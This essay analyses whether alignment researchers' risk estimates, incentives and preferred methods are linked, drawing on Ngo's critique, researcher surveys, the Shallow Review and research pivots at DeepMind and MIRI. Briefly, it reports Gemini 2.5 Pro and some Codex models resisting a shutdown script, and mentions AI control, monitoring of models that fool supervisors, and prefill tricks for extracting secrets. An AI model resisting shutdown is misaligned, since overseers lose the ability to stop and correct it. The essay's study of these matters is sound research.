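In August 2026, Ngo published *What just happened?*, a history of how alignment researchers helped make AI more capable. According to Ngo, the community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and people came to justify their research fairly directly by its expected consequences. He thinks this invited rationalisation, because the future could go in so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find a scenario in which the project they already want to do helps.

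One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 and remembers John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, arguing that it could be considered alignment research, roughly because models would be more honest if they could look things up. This argument was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

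Another example is the "overhang" argument. If one input to AI progress falls behind the others, it may catch up quickly later, and AI could then improve dangerously fast. Some researchers concluded that it was safer to make progress early. Ngo objects that people made this argument about whichever input they wanted to work on and assumed that something else would hold AI back. If enough people do this, nothing is left to hold it back. A commenter replied that the argument is about how fast AI improves once it is close to being dangerous, not about how soon it gets there. On that reading, early progress could still leave people more time at that stage.

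Ngo includes himself in the criticism. He says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While writing *What just happened?*, he found that he had once strongly downvoted a post on the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. These admissions are more convincing than his claims about other people's motives, because he knows his own motives better and gains little by admitting to them.

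He also says he can't reliably judge whether speeding up AI was bad for the world. His main conclusion is that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they say they want shouldn't be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that doesn't hold them accountable.

### How a job could change a belief

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described in the comments how incentives might change what people believe. In early 2023, his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group decided not to publish these ideas and continued its theoretical work. It got almost no credit for this, and for the next few years it had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

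Kulveit thinks the beliefs of people in this position gradually shift until the work that pays seems harmless or even helpful. He doesn't think they usually decide to risk everyone's lives for money. For someone at an AI company, this shift could both lower their estimate of the risk and make experiments on the company's models seem more valuable.

A commenter who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 said the company advised researchers who were asked about existential risk to say that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. According to the commenter, changing this guidance took months of internal campaigning, and the resistance came mainly from middle managers, not from the top. If the account is accurate, the company influenced what its researchers said about risk in public, though they may have believed something else.

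Other parts of the field have the opposite incentives. Another commenter said that having worked at an AI company, especially on capabilities, badly damages a person's reputation in their circle, and that they are much more likely to invite the agent foundations researcher Scott Garrabrant to private events. Anyone seeking respect in that circle would have reason to express a high P(doom) and admire theory. Both sets of incentives could therefore contribute to the same correlation, with companies rewarding low estimates and experiments while some of their critics reward high estimates and theory.

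### Replies to Ngo

Wei Dai, who has written on LessWrong since its early days, thinks Ngo gives too little weight to how bad people are at strategy and philosophy. His main example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which for years planned to have a small team, possibly with only one philosopher, build a self-improving friendly AI. MIRI was not prestigious and its staff took the risk very seriously, so a desire for status or a relaxed view of the danger can't easily explain the plan. Ngo replied that the plan at least failed gracefully, because it started with working out the theory rather than spending heavily on systems nobody understood. If Wei Dai is right, a bad argument for speeding up AI is weak evidence of a hidden motive, since people also make bad strategic arguments without one.

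Other commenters asked what Ngo was comparing the past decade with. One argued that to say the community made things worse, we should compare what happened with a world in which the community did nothing. Alignment would probably have advanced further if everyone who cared about it had worked on nothing else, but that doesn't mean the community did harm, just as we wouldn't say that effective altruists harmed animals because some of them worked on the long-term future instead of animal welfare. The people Ngo criticises also thought that speeding up AI was bad in itself but that other benefits could outweigh the harm, so the size of the harm matters.

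Ngo answered that he couldn't show that the harms outweighed the benefits, because both depend on comparisons that nobody can make reliably. He pointed instead to signs that people weren't reasoning carefully, such as the first version of Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF, which he said didn't mention ChatGPT. Ngo wants the community to treat arguments that depend on such comparisons as rationalisations unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. The commenter thought this would rule out too many good plans, and preferred that people do their best to reason about consequences even though some will rationalise.

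Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic than Christiano and had no stake in OpenAI's success, had praised its early work on human feedback. Others explained that the praise was for a follow-up paper on summarising text, mainly because the researchers had foreseen that their method would break down if they pushed it too far and had measured by how much. Ngo said this evidence moved him slightly towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

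Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended mainstream empirical research. Ngo had criticised Christiano's decision to work on RLHF as a step towards more ambitious methods. Marks thinks studying the simple method first is good science. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the debate itself had helped or only the training on people's judgements. He also thinks Ngo overestimates how well anyone can recognise progress by argument alone, which makes it easy to fall for intellectual fads.

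Marks agrees that alignment research has often made AI more profitable, but he considers this nearly unavoidable, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. He believes that current models could cause far more harm than they do. People can also read much of the models' reasoning, which might not have been true of other kinds of AI. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of them to luck. This disagreement is again about method, and neither needs to suspect the other's motives to hold his view.

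Marks did find one of Ngo's arguments compelling. He thinks he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano and Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, so he should change his own choices if theirs made things worse. He asked for a more careful comparison of the harm and the benefits first.

### Telling motives from sincere disagreement

Someone can believe a true claim for a bad reason, so finding a motive behind an argument doesn't refute it. We would still want to know how much of the disagreement about priorities would remain if researchers had different jobs, funders and friends.

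People who think the risk is low are more willing to join an AI company, so comparing employees with people elsewhere isn't enough to show that the job affects their views. Asking the same people for their risk estimates and preferred methods before and after they change jobs would be more informative. If their views moved towards those of their new colleagues without any new evidence about AI, this would suggest that the job had an effect. It wouldn't prove that they were rationalising, since people can also learn from their colleagues.

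In *What just happened?*, Ngo suggests that individuals state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and then either admit when events disprove those beliefs or announce that their reasons have changed. This would make it easier to notice someone who repeatedly finds new reasons for the same decision. Marks checks his own motives by asking whether he would be happy for every AI developer to read his research. If he would, he probably isn't doing it just to help Anthropic win. He says that he has recently published less of his work, partly because some of it would make competitors' models more valuable, and that this may be a bad sign.

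To test whether trust in abstract argument is the common cause, we could measure it with questions unrelated to AI. If it explains the whole correlation, knowing someone's P(doom) shouldn't help us predict which method they prefer among people who trust such arguments to the same degree.

So far, the evidence about motives consists mostly of insiders' recollections, and many of these insiders have taken a side. Ngo, for example, now works on agent foundations, one of the few fields he considers robustly good. Inferring motives from actions is also risky. Ngo once wrote that Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's research on how models improve with scale and later co-founded Anthropic, was unwilling to hold back even a paper that would obviously speed up AI. Ngo had inferred this from Amodei's role as team leader and senior author. He withdrew the claim after commenters reported that the paper had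 been delayed by about six months and that, according to one source, Amodei had opposed publishing it.

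## What surveys of researchers show

None of the surveys described below directly tests whether risk estimates or research methods divide alignment researchers. That would require asking the same people how likely they think catastrophe is, which research they would fund first, and which methods they trust, and none of the surveys collected all three. They do show how far estimates differ between colleagues, and how much an answer can depend on how respondents interpret the question.

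### Bensinger's survey of 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been for each of two reasons: humanity doing too little technical safety research (median 20%, mean about 30%), and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended (median 30%, mean about 40%). Individual answers ranged from about 2% to about 98%. The results describe the field before ChatGPT was released.

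Bensinger also asked people to tick one box if they had done a lot of technical safety research and another if they had done a lot of governance or strategy research. The survey links each person's risk estimate to a type of work, but the categories are very broad. Someone who worked on agent foundations and someone who worked on RLHF would both have ticked "technical".

Twenty-seven respondents named their employer. Bensinger later gave these figures for the probability that AI systems would fail to do what their deployers intended:

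| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All who named an employer other than MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| No employer given | 45% | 35% |

MIRI was the main home of agent foundations, so the table fits the common impression that people who favour theory have high risk estimates. But data on five people at one organisation can't show why. The researchers' estimates might have shaped their methods, their methods might have shaped their estimates, or MIRI's hiring and culture might have shaped both.

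Colleagues also disagreed. At the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre in Oxford, one technical researcher answered 20% for too little research and 40% for systems not doing what was intended, while another answered 10% for both. Two of the institute's strategy researchers gave answers very close to 10% for both, and a member of its general staff answered exactly 10% for both. The second technical researcher's estimates were therefore closer to those of the strategy researchers and general staff member than to those of the other technical researcher.

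The comparison between technical and strategy researchers is even less conclusive. Nineteen respondents did technical or strategy research at MIRI, OpenAI, FHI or the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Ten of the 15 technical researchers gave more than a 10% chance that too little technical research would cause humanity to lose much of its future, compared with one of the four who did only strategy research. If we dealt out the same 19 answers at random, the group of four would get at most one of the answers above 10% about 18% of the time.

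In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at such organisations would give more than 10%, but only 58% of the 19 did. He thought the field had partly changed since then and that his original claim had probably been too confident.

### The same risk with different hopes for research

Bensinger's two questions are more informative when we compare each person's answers to both. He explained that the question about technical research concerned how much worse our future would be than that of a similar world that made a huge effort, such as having ten thousand top researchers work on safety for 200 years before AGI arrives. If someone's answer to this question is much lower than their answer about systems not doing what was intended, they think that even such an effort would leave much of the danger in place.

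| Too little technical research | Systems don't do what deployers intended | The respondent's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | Many things besides technical research need a major effort |
| 20% | 50% | Work on deployment is very important and doesn't count as technical research |
| 26% | 66% | Developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, competition might rule it out, or there might be no solution |
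| 73% | 70% | Some AI risks other than misalignment also have technical solutions |

Two respondents put the chance that misaligned AI would ruin the future at 66% and 70%, but one put the loss from too little technical research at 26% and the other at 73%. Their estimates of misalignment alone would not have shown this large disagreement about what technical research could achieve. Two others put the chance of ruin at 90% and 50% but gave the same figure for technical research.

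This supports the distinction between P(doom) and the value of extra work. It doesn't show what any of the four would have funded, because Bensinger asked about technical research as a whole. Someone could think technical research matters enormously but most existing kinds are useless.

### How the wording moved answers

Many respondents explained how they had read the questions, and some said what they would have answered on another reading.

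| Original answer | Different reading | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% that systems don't do what deployers intended | Leave out futures that disappoint because AI never becomes capable enough | About 15% |
| 56% that systems don't do what deployers intended | Take "intended" literally, since deployers might intend something bad | 38% |
| 96% that systems don't do what deployers intended | Don't count a catastrophe as unintended if the deployers didn't care what happened | About 85% |
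| 15% for too little technical research | Let the careful researchers build the AI themselves instead of handing over a blueprint | About 30% |

The respondent who went from 50% to 15% had read the question differently, without changing their underlying views. They had noticed that AI might fail to do what people want simply because it isn't capable enough, and that a world without advanced AI might fall far short of the best possible future. Their answer moved by 35 percentage points, while the gap between the OpenAI and MIRI medians was 44 points. The two organisations probably did disagree, but a different reading of the question can change an answer by nearly as much as a disagreement between schools of thought.

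The word "drastically" was also ambiguous. One respondent didn't know whether it covered a future that is far better than the present but could have been better still, and chose a number between the answers for the two readings. In the later discussion, Bensinger said he would count a loss of 10% of humanity's potential, while another commenter had understood the term to mean losing most of it. Bensinger had left the threshold vague because he thought most AI catastrophes would destroy nearly all of the future's value, so the exact figure wouldn't matter. That is reasonable for someone who expects extinction, but someone who mainly fears that people will gradually lose influence might give a high or a low answer depending on the threshold. Researchers with different threat models could then appear to disagree about the size of the risk.

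### Who answered, and who didn't

About 38% of the people Bensinger contacted replied. If the 73 who didn't reply would have put the risk from AI systems not doing what was intended at 10% on average, the mean for everyone he contacted would have been about 21%, roughly half the 40% mean among those who replied. We have no particular reason to believe they would have said 10%, but the survey doesn't rule it out.

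Some people may also have replied because of their views. Bensinger ran the survey after an argument on the EA Forum in which he criticised someone for giving AI risk scenarios too low a probability. He acknowledged that following the argument or knowing that he worked at MIRI might have changed some people's answers. MIRI staff were slightly overrepresented, making up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. Nobody named DeepMind as their employer, although he had sent the survey there.

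The 2020 survey of catastrophe scenarios, which went to some of the same organisations, also asked for the overall risk. The median answer was only 10%, although the question included deliberate misuse of AI and we would therefore expect a higher figure than Bensinger's. One of the people who ran the survey suggested that the difference came from a mixture of wording, chance and the number of MIRI staff, since only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. Bensinger pointed to the answer scale. His respondents typed in a number, but those in the 2020 survey chose from a list that started with the lowest option and had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Such a list may lead people to think that low answers are normal.

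Respondents may also adjust their estimates to suit their audience. A commenter who had taken the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to something they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. They gave their real estimate anyway, but had also noticed themselves giving unusually low probabilities in conversation with people they thought a high one would put off. If this is common, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than public statements. Another commenter objected that anonymity can't fully explain the higher figures in Bensinger's survey, because three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower ones.

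For these reasons, the medians of 20% and 30% are poor estimates of what the field believed, and worse estimates of the risk itself. One reader asked people not to cite the survey as showing that experts predict a 30% chance of doom. Comparisons between answers from the same person are somewhat more reliable, because a bias that shifts both answers in the same direction by a similar amount distorts the difference between them less.

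### Field's survey of AI experts

Field surveyed a very different population, emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Of these, 111 took part. About two thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Safety researchers made up 9%, and most of them came through a fellowship in Cambridge that had also funded the survey. There were probably only seven or eight of them, judging from the published percentages and averages.

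Field asked people to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He did not ask for a probability of catastrophe. He took the statements from the objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
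| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who thought that AIs would be tools also tended to think that we could switch them off and that others exaggerated the danger. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool and contrasts it with the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The two groups overlap a good deal. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than academics to expect a drive for self-preservation, but far less likely to believe that an off switch would always work.

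He also asked how familiar people were with various concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The survey's abstract states that only 21% had heard of it, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the rest knew a little.

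The least concerned people were usually the least familiar with AI safety ideas. For example, 15% of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

Learning about AI safety could plausibly make people take the risks more seriously, but the relationship is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could easily lie between about −0.05 and −0.40. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern even if the reading changed nobody's mind.

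As part of his survey, Field ran an experiment in which he gave each participant one of four texts at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. When participants rated the statements again afterwards, they were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small for Field to tell whether the texts had made a difference. Only 87 people got beyond this stage, or about 22 for each text, so he could have missed a moderate effect. Reading a short extract is also a poor substitute for knowing a subject. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read the arguments.

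The closest Field came to asking about priorities was asking when people should build AGI. Respondents who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never to be built rated it 1.8, so beliefs about risk were related to policy preferences. But wanting to delay AGI doesn't show which research someone favors, because they could hope researchers will use the time for agent foundations, interpretability or better monitoring.

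### AI experts at large and alignment researchers

These results may not apply to the dispute within alignment. Field compares his two groups with Steinhardt's distinction between the engineering and philosophy approaches, but he calls the divide in his data "related but distinct". His safety researchers knew more about theoretical safety concepts than the other experts and slightly less about standard machine learning, and they were much more worried. This could suggest that knowledge of theory and high risk estimates go together.

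However, this conclusion comes from comparing safety researchers with everybody else. Suppose we survey 100 AI experts from outside the safety field and 100 alignment researchers, with these invented results:

| | High risk estimate | Low risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts who prefer theory | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Alignment researchers who prefer theory | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Everyone who prefers theory | 41 of 90 (46%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |

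In the combined sample, people with high P(doom) estimates are more than twice as likely to prefer theory. But within each group, the share who prefer theory doesn't vary with their estimates. It is 10% among outside experts and 50% among alignment researchers. The overall pattern appears only because alignment researchers are both more worried and more interested in theory than outside experts. Combining groups could also hide a real relationship within one of them.

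Field's explanation in terms of familiarity has a similar problem. Ngo and Shah both know what instrumental convergence is, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain their disagreement. A factor that barely varies within a group can't explain much of the disagreement there, even if it explains a lot of the difference between that group and outsiders. Field's sample also included only seven or eight safety researchers, too few to study their disagreements with each other.

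The same applies to the much larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group that polls thousands of authors from machine learning conferences. According to Field, roughly 40% of its respondents saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Concern therefore extends well beyond the safety field, but most of these authors have never had to choose between alignment agendas.

Interviews give people more room to explain their reasoning. Field mentions that Vael Gates, who interviewed around 100 AI experts, found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing. This fits the idea that trust in abstract argument influences who worries about AI, though again it concerns experts in general. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety specialists, using a standard list of questions. The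 interviewer hoped to capture ideas that were too vague or intuitive for earlier surveys, and left out the details of technical concepts. Such interviews can show how one person's beliefs fit together, but 17 people are too few to establish how common a combination of beliefs is.

### What the Shallow Review records about agendas

Another option is to study research agendas instead of researchers. For many entries, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* records a general approach, such as engineering or the science of cognition, and a target case, which is roughly how bad a scenario the work is designed for. These labels match the rows and columns of Ngo's table in *Defining alignment research*, so we can check whether agendas that take a scientific approach also target worse cases.

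The table below does this for 22 of the review's roughly 70 agendas. Most of these 22 are about controlling or interpreting current models, and none are about agent foundations or evaluations.

| General approach | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case | Varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering only | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineering mixed with science | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Science of behaviour or cognition | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

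All eleven pure engineering agendas aim at the average case. They include filtering dangerous material out of training data, monitoring a model's written reasoning, and *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), in which weaker models supervise stronger ones. None of the seven purely scientific agendas aims at the average case. Reverse-engineering networks and extracting information that a model contains but does not reveal both aim at the worst case. AI control is the one agenda combining engineering and science that aims at the worst case, because it assumes that the models are already trying to get around their safeguards.

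This is the clearest pattern in any of the data, and it is what we would expect if views about difficulty and method are correlated. But the reviewers assigned both labels themselves. They say they aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry. A reviewer who believes that engineering can only handle the easier cases will tend to label an engineering agenda "average case", so the table might mainly reflect that the reviewers think about the field as Ngo does. His categories don't force this result, since he classed robustness to deliberate attacks as worst-case engineering.

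Ngo and the reviewers also classify some work differently. Ngo regards pragmatic interpretability as nominally engineering, but the review's entry, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), labels its approach "cognitive" and gives no target case, so it isn't in the table. Ngo put mechanistic interpretability in the pessimistic column, while the review puts reverse engineering in the worst-case column. He counted scalable oversight as a science of behaviour for pessimistic cases, but the reviewers count weak-to-strong generalisation, one form of it, as engineering for the average case. Moving weak-to-strong generalisation to Ngo's category would not change the overall pattern. The disagreement over pragmatic interpretability is more of a problem, because Ngo and the DeepMind team were arguing partly about whether such work is science or engineering.

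Researchers don't always accept the labels either. A commenter on the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, who seems to belong to one of the groups listed, said the group's work was "definitely not worst-case" and should count as pessimistic. Someone from the consultancy AE Studio reported that its entry in the 2025 edition gave nonexistent titles for three publications and listed a critique that didn't exist. These mistakes don't affect the table, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single entry.

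The table also gives every agenda the same weight, regardless of how many people work on it. Arb Research, which produces the review, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse engineering and only 2 to 20 on weak-to-strong generalisation. It estimates that post-training teams at AI companies, who adjust models by optimising their output, have more than 500 people "in some sense". The reviewers admit that they mostly capture work that people can already write papers about. That probably leaves out some early theoretical work, which would matter a great deal when comparing theory with experiment.

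The case an agenda targets is also separate from its researchers' P(doom). Christiano looked for methods that would work in the worst case while his own estimate of the risk was moderate. The entry on monitoring a model's reasoning is labelled "average case", but it lists a superintelligence that fools its human supervisors among the problems the work might help with. Someone could work on monitoring because they expect alignment to be easy, or because they are very worried and think monitoring is the best safeguard that can be ready in time.

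The review gives risk estimates from the leaders of five large AI companies, alongside the share of each company's staff who work on safety. At the company whose leaders put the chance of doom at 25%, the share is below 5%. It is below 1% at the company whose leaders say 20%, and below 3% at one whose leaders say about 2%. These shares are only upper limits, so we can't rank the companies with confidence. They also measure how much safety work a company pays for, not which kind it prefers.

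Individual researchers are even harder to classify, because many work on several agendas. The review lists Owain Evans and James Chua under both the monitoring of models' reasoning and emergent misalignment, which is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to behave badly in general. The review classifies the monitoring work as engineering for the average case and the emergent misalignment work as a science of behaviour for pessimistic cases. Each researcher's risk estimate, whatever it is, has to be compatible with both kinds of work.

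## What researchers' changes of direction show

A survey records what people believe at one moment, but individual cases can show what happens when one belief changes and another doesn't. If a researcher takes up different work while their P(doom) stays the same, a change in that estimate can't explain the switch.

### Unusual combinations of views

Ngo's dispute with Shah suggests sorting researchers by whether their P(doom) is above 50% and by whether they expect incremental work to reduce the risk.

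| | Expects incremental work to help | Doubts that it reliably helps |
|---|---|---|
| P(doom) below 50% | Christiano (August 2026) | Ngo (December 2025) |
| P(doom) above 50% | Kokotajlo, as Ngo describes him (December 2025) | MIRI's leaders, as Seth Herd describes them |

Only the top row relies on what people have said about themselves. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls current alignment research great work and says his probability of AI takeover is similar to 20–30%. Even his place in the table depends on how we define doom and where we draw the line. In 2023 he put the probability of humanity irreversibly damaging its future at 46%, which is close to the line. If we moved the line down to 20%, he would probably belong in the bottom row, and we couldn't place Ngo at all, because he said only "below 50%".

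Herd puts the MIRI leaders' estimate at about 99% in *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a response to the institute's 2024 communications strategy. He says he doesn't speak for MIRI.

Kokotajlo's place is the least certain. Ngo says Kokotajlo believes that a change of chief executive at one AI company matters a great deal, but someone could believe that and still expect little from gradual improvements in monitoring, for example. Kokotajlo also disputes that his work is incremental. Ngo acknowledged this but still thought the description was accurate.

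Ngo himself says that both unusual combinations are rare, and a strong correlation can have rare exceptions. Suppose that among 100 researchers, 45 have a low P(doom) and trust incremental work, 45 have a high P(doom) and distrust it, and five hold each of the unusual combinations. The correlation is then 0.8, and we could correctly guess a person's view of incremental work from their P(doom) nine times out of ten. A table with one name in each cell makes the two beliefs look unrelated only because it leaves out how many people hold each combination.

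The exceptions do show that someone can doubt incremental work without expecting doom. Shah, who knows the field well, had inferred from roughly this kind of doubt that Ngo expected doom, and was wrong. The evidence he later listed included Ngo's apparent assumption that alignment is very hard and the resemblance between Ngo's writing and that of people with a high P(doom). Shah remembered Ngo arguing against Yudkowsky's pessimism in late 2021, but thought Ngo had since changed his mind.

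We should also be careful about using the table to explain priorities. Someone who doubts that incremental work helps will not put it first, so the right-hand column partly repeats the choice we want to explain. Changes of direction are more useful because people usually say what persuaded them.

### DeepMind's interpretability team

Nanda's team at DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each component corresponds to a concept people can understand. The team hoped these tools would eventually provide a readable description of anything happening inside a model.

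At first the researchers measured how closely the components could reproduce the original activity. They found designs that improved this score, but they didn't know how good the score had to be for the tool to be useful, or what a partial improvement meant. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the team published its post, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

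The team learned more when it tried to use autoencoders for practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from a few understandable components would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Results were similarly poor when researchers tried to remove knowledge from a model. Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, or internal signals of whether the model knows facts about a particular person. The team concluded that autoencoders were useful but didn't deserve as much of the field's effort as they were getting. It doubts that it could have reached this conclusion with any confidence from the original score.

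Google DeepMind's post also gives reasons for thinking that complete reverse-engineering is still far away. Larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones miss, so some of what a small one leaves out is meaningful. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. Researchers have also tried to build networks that are easy to understand from the start, but the team sees no sign that this will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

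Simple methods did better than the team had expected. In one project, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Nanda told Wiblin that he had thought the behaviour might be a real danger sign, while his manager had always found it boring. The explanation didn't hold for every model, though. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

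None of these reasons is an estimate of P(doom), though time does play a part. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the barriers to deep understanding are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI. But the team's case for feedback doesn't depend on short timelines. The team published its views on which problems to study in a separate post, because it thought people could agree with its approach and disagree about where to apply it. A prediction about what AGI will be like would matter more. The team accepts that anyone who expects AGI to be wildly different from language models would be less excited about its work, and about nearly all other experiments on current models.

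The team's account supports the view that people can change their research for reasons of method. But we can't tell whether anyone's P(doom) stayed the same, because the team gave no estimate from before or after the change. The team did change its judgement about what research could achieve. Wiblin summarised Nanda's view of interpretability as having gone from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

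A researcher can have good reason to change projects even if their P(doom) barely moves. Suppose complete reverse-engineering would reduce the risk by ten percentage points if it worked, while a more modest project has an even chance of reducing it by one point. If reverse-engineering has a 10% chance of working, it reduces the risk by one point on average, twice as much as the modest project. If disappointing results lower that chance to 2%, the average reduction falls to 0.2 points, less than half that of the modest project. The researcher should then switch, but their overall risk estimate should rise by at most 0.8 points, which no survey would pick up.

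### How far to trust the team's reasons

The team published its reasons after it had changed direction, so hindsight may have shaped them. Its main example, the repair of the alignment tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, can't have started the change, because Nanda described his new view to Wiblin in July 2025 and Anthropic didn't release that model until September. The team acknowledges in a footnote that its beliefs come from many projects and that this one is just an unusually clear demonstration. The example is still evidence for the new approach, particularly because the team would have predicted in 2024 that autoencoders would make this kind of problem easier, but the autoencoders did no better than a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts.

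Institutions could also have influenced the change. The team denies that it needed to prove its usefulness to Google and points out that people outside AI companies had argued for much the same approach. It also thanks Shah, a DeepMind colleague, for many long discussions and for being right about many of these points well before the team was. The researchers may have eventually been persuaded by good arguments, or they may have gradually adopted a colleague's views. A commenter who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of important safety problems blamed the field's earlier enthusiasm for it on "genius worship" and thought the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable. Many readers disagreed with the comment.

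Even people who accept the need for feedback disagree about which experiments provide it. In one exchange, in which neither person appealed to a risk estimate, a commenter preferred experiments on models that researchers have altered to resemble future ones. For example, researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first few words of its answer. A more capable model may recognise this trick, so the commenter would teach a current model about it and see whether it still works. Someone, apparently Nanda, replied that altered models are good for testing a specific prediction, but that researchers who explore them freely may just be studying the side effects of the alteration.

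Other researchers have seen the same slow progress and reached the opposite conclusion. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that he doesn't think any existing approach to mechanistic interpretability can fully explain the AlgZoo networks, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with billions or more in large language models. He called both ARC's plan and ambitious interpretability extremely hard, and said he understood why people had chosen something more pragmatic. But he wants an exhaustive explanation, whereas Nanda's team is satisfied with a partial one that helps with a task. Nanda's team therefore treats the slow progress as evidence against aiming for a full explanation, while Christiano takes it as a sign of how much work remains.

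### MIRI's turn to advocating a halt

MIRI, once the main home of agent foundations, now tries to persuade people to stop developing AGI. According to Herd, its leaders know that this probably won't work, but they consider it the least hopeless option.

In his account, Herd puts most weight on the difficulty of alignment. He summarises MIRI's argument in three steps: people will build AI that is more capable than humans and pursues goals on its own, those goals won't match human goals closely enough, and the result will be doom. He suggests that Yudkowsky is so confident because he thinks a superintelligence would have to care about the future state of the world, and would therefore resist anyone who tried to shut it down or change its goals. Herd guesses that this argument raises Yudkowsky's P(doom) from perhaps 90% to more than 99%.

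One reply to Herd traced the confidence to a longer set of beliefs about how any powerful mind must work. The commenter thought that many alignment researchers would give some or most of these beliefs a probability above 80%, while people close to MIRI give all of them about 95% or more. If an argument needs five independent claims to be true, its probability is 77% when each claim is 95% likely, but only 33% when each is 80% likely. The beliefs are unlikely to be independent, so the real gap would probably be smaller.

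Herd thinks people underestimate how much of MIRI's position depends on human weakness. He says its leaders have occasionally remarked that alignment might be fairly easy and people would still have a very good chance of getting it wrong. Rival teams cut corners and discover problems too late. A halt would address this danger, while a better alignment technique might not, because developers could fail to use it properly. Part of the case for a halt therefore doesn't depend on alignment being hard.

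Shortage of time matters less in Herd's version, in which it makes no difference whether AI takes a day or a hundred years to outsmart people. Herd doesn't discuss MIRI's own lack of progress either, but Ngo does. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, he wrote that MIRI, Christiano and a few others had once worked towards fundamental scientific progress in understanding intelligence, and that Yudkowsky and various others no longer think such progress is plausible. Another commenter credited MIRI with changing its strategy in response to evidence and arguments, although too slowly. These descriptions all come from outsiders, so they are weaker evidence of MIRI's reasons than the DeepMind team's explanation is of its own.

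If Ngo is right, MIRI may have kept its view of what good research looks like but lost hope that anyone would do enough of it. Ngo and Yudkowsky both value fundamental understanding over incremental work. Ngo thinks such understanding is still achievable and wants more people to pursue it, and he puts his P(doom) below 50%, while Yudkowsky's institute campaigns for a halt. Their shared standard for research can't explain that difference, but their expectations about progress or their estimates of the risk could. Because they differ on both, this comparison alone can't show how much each matters.

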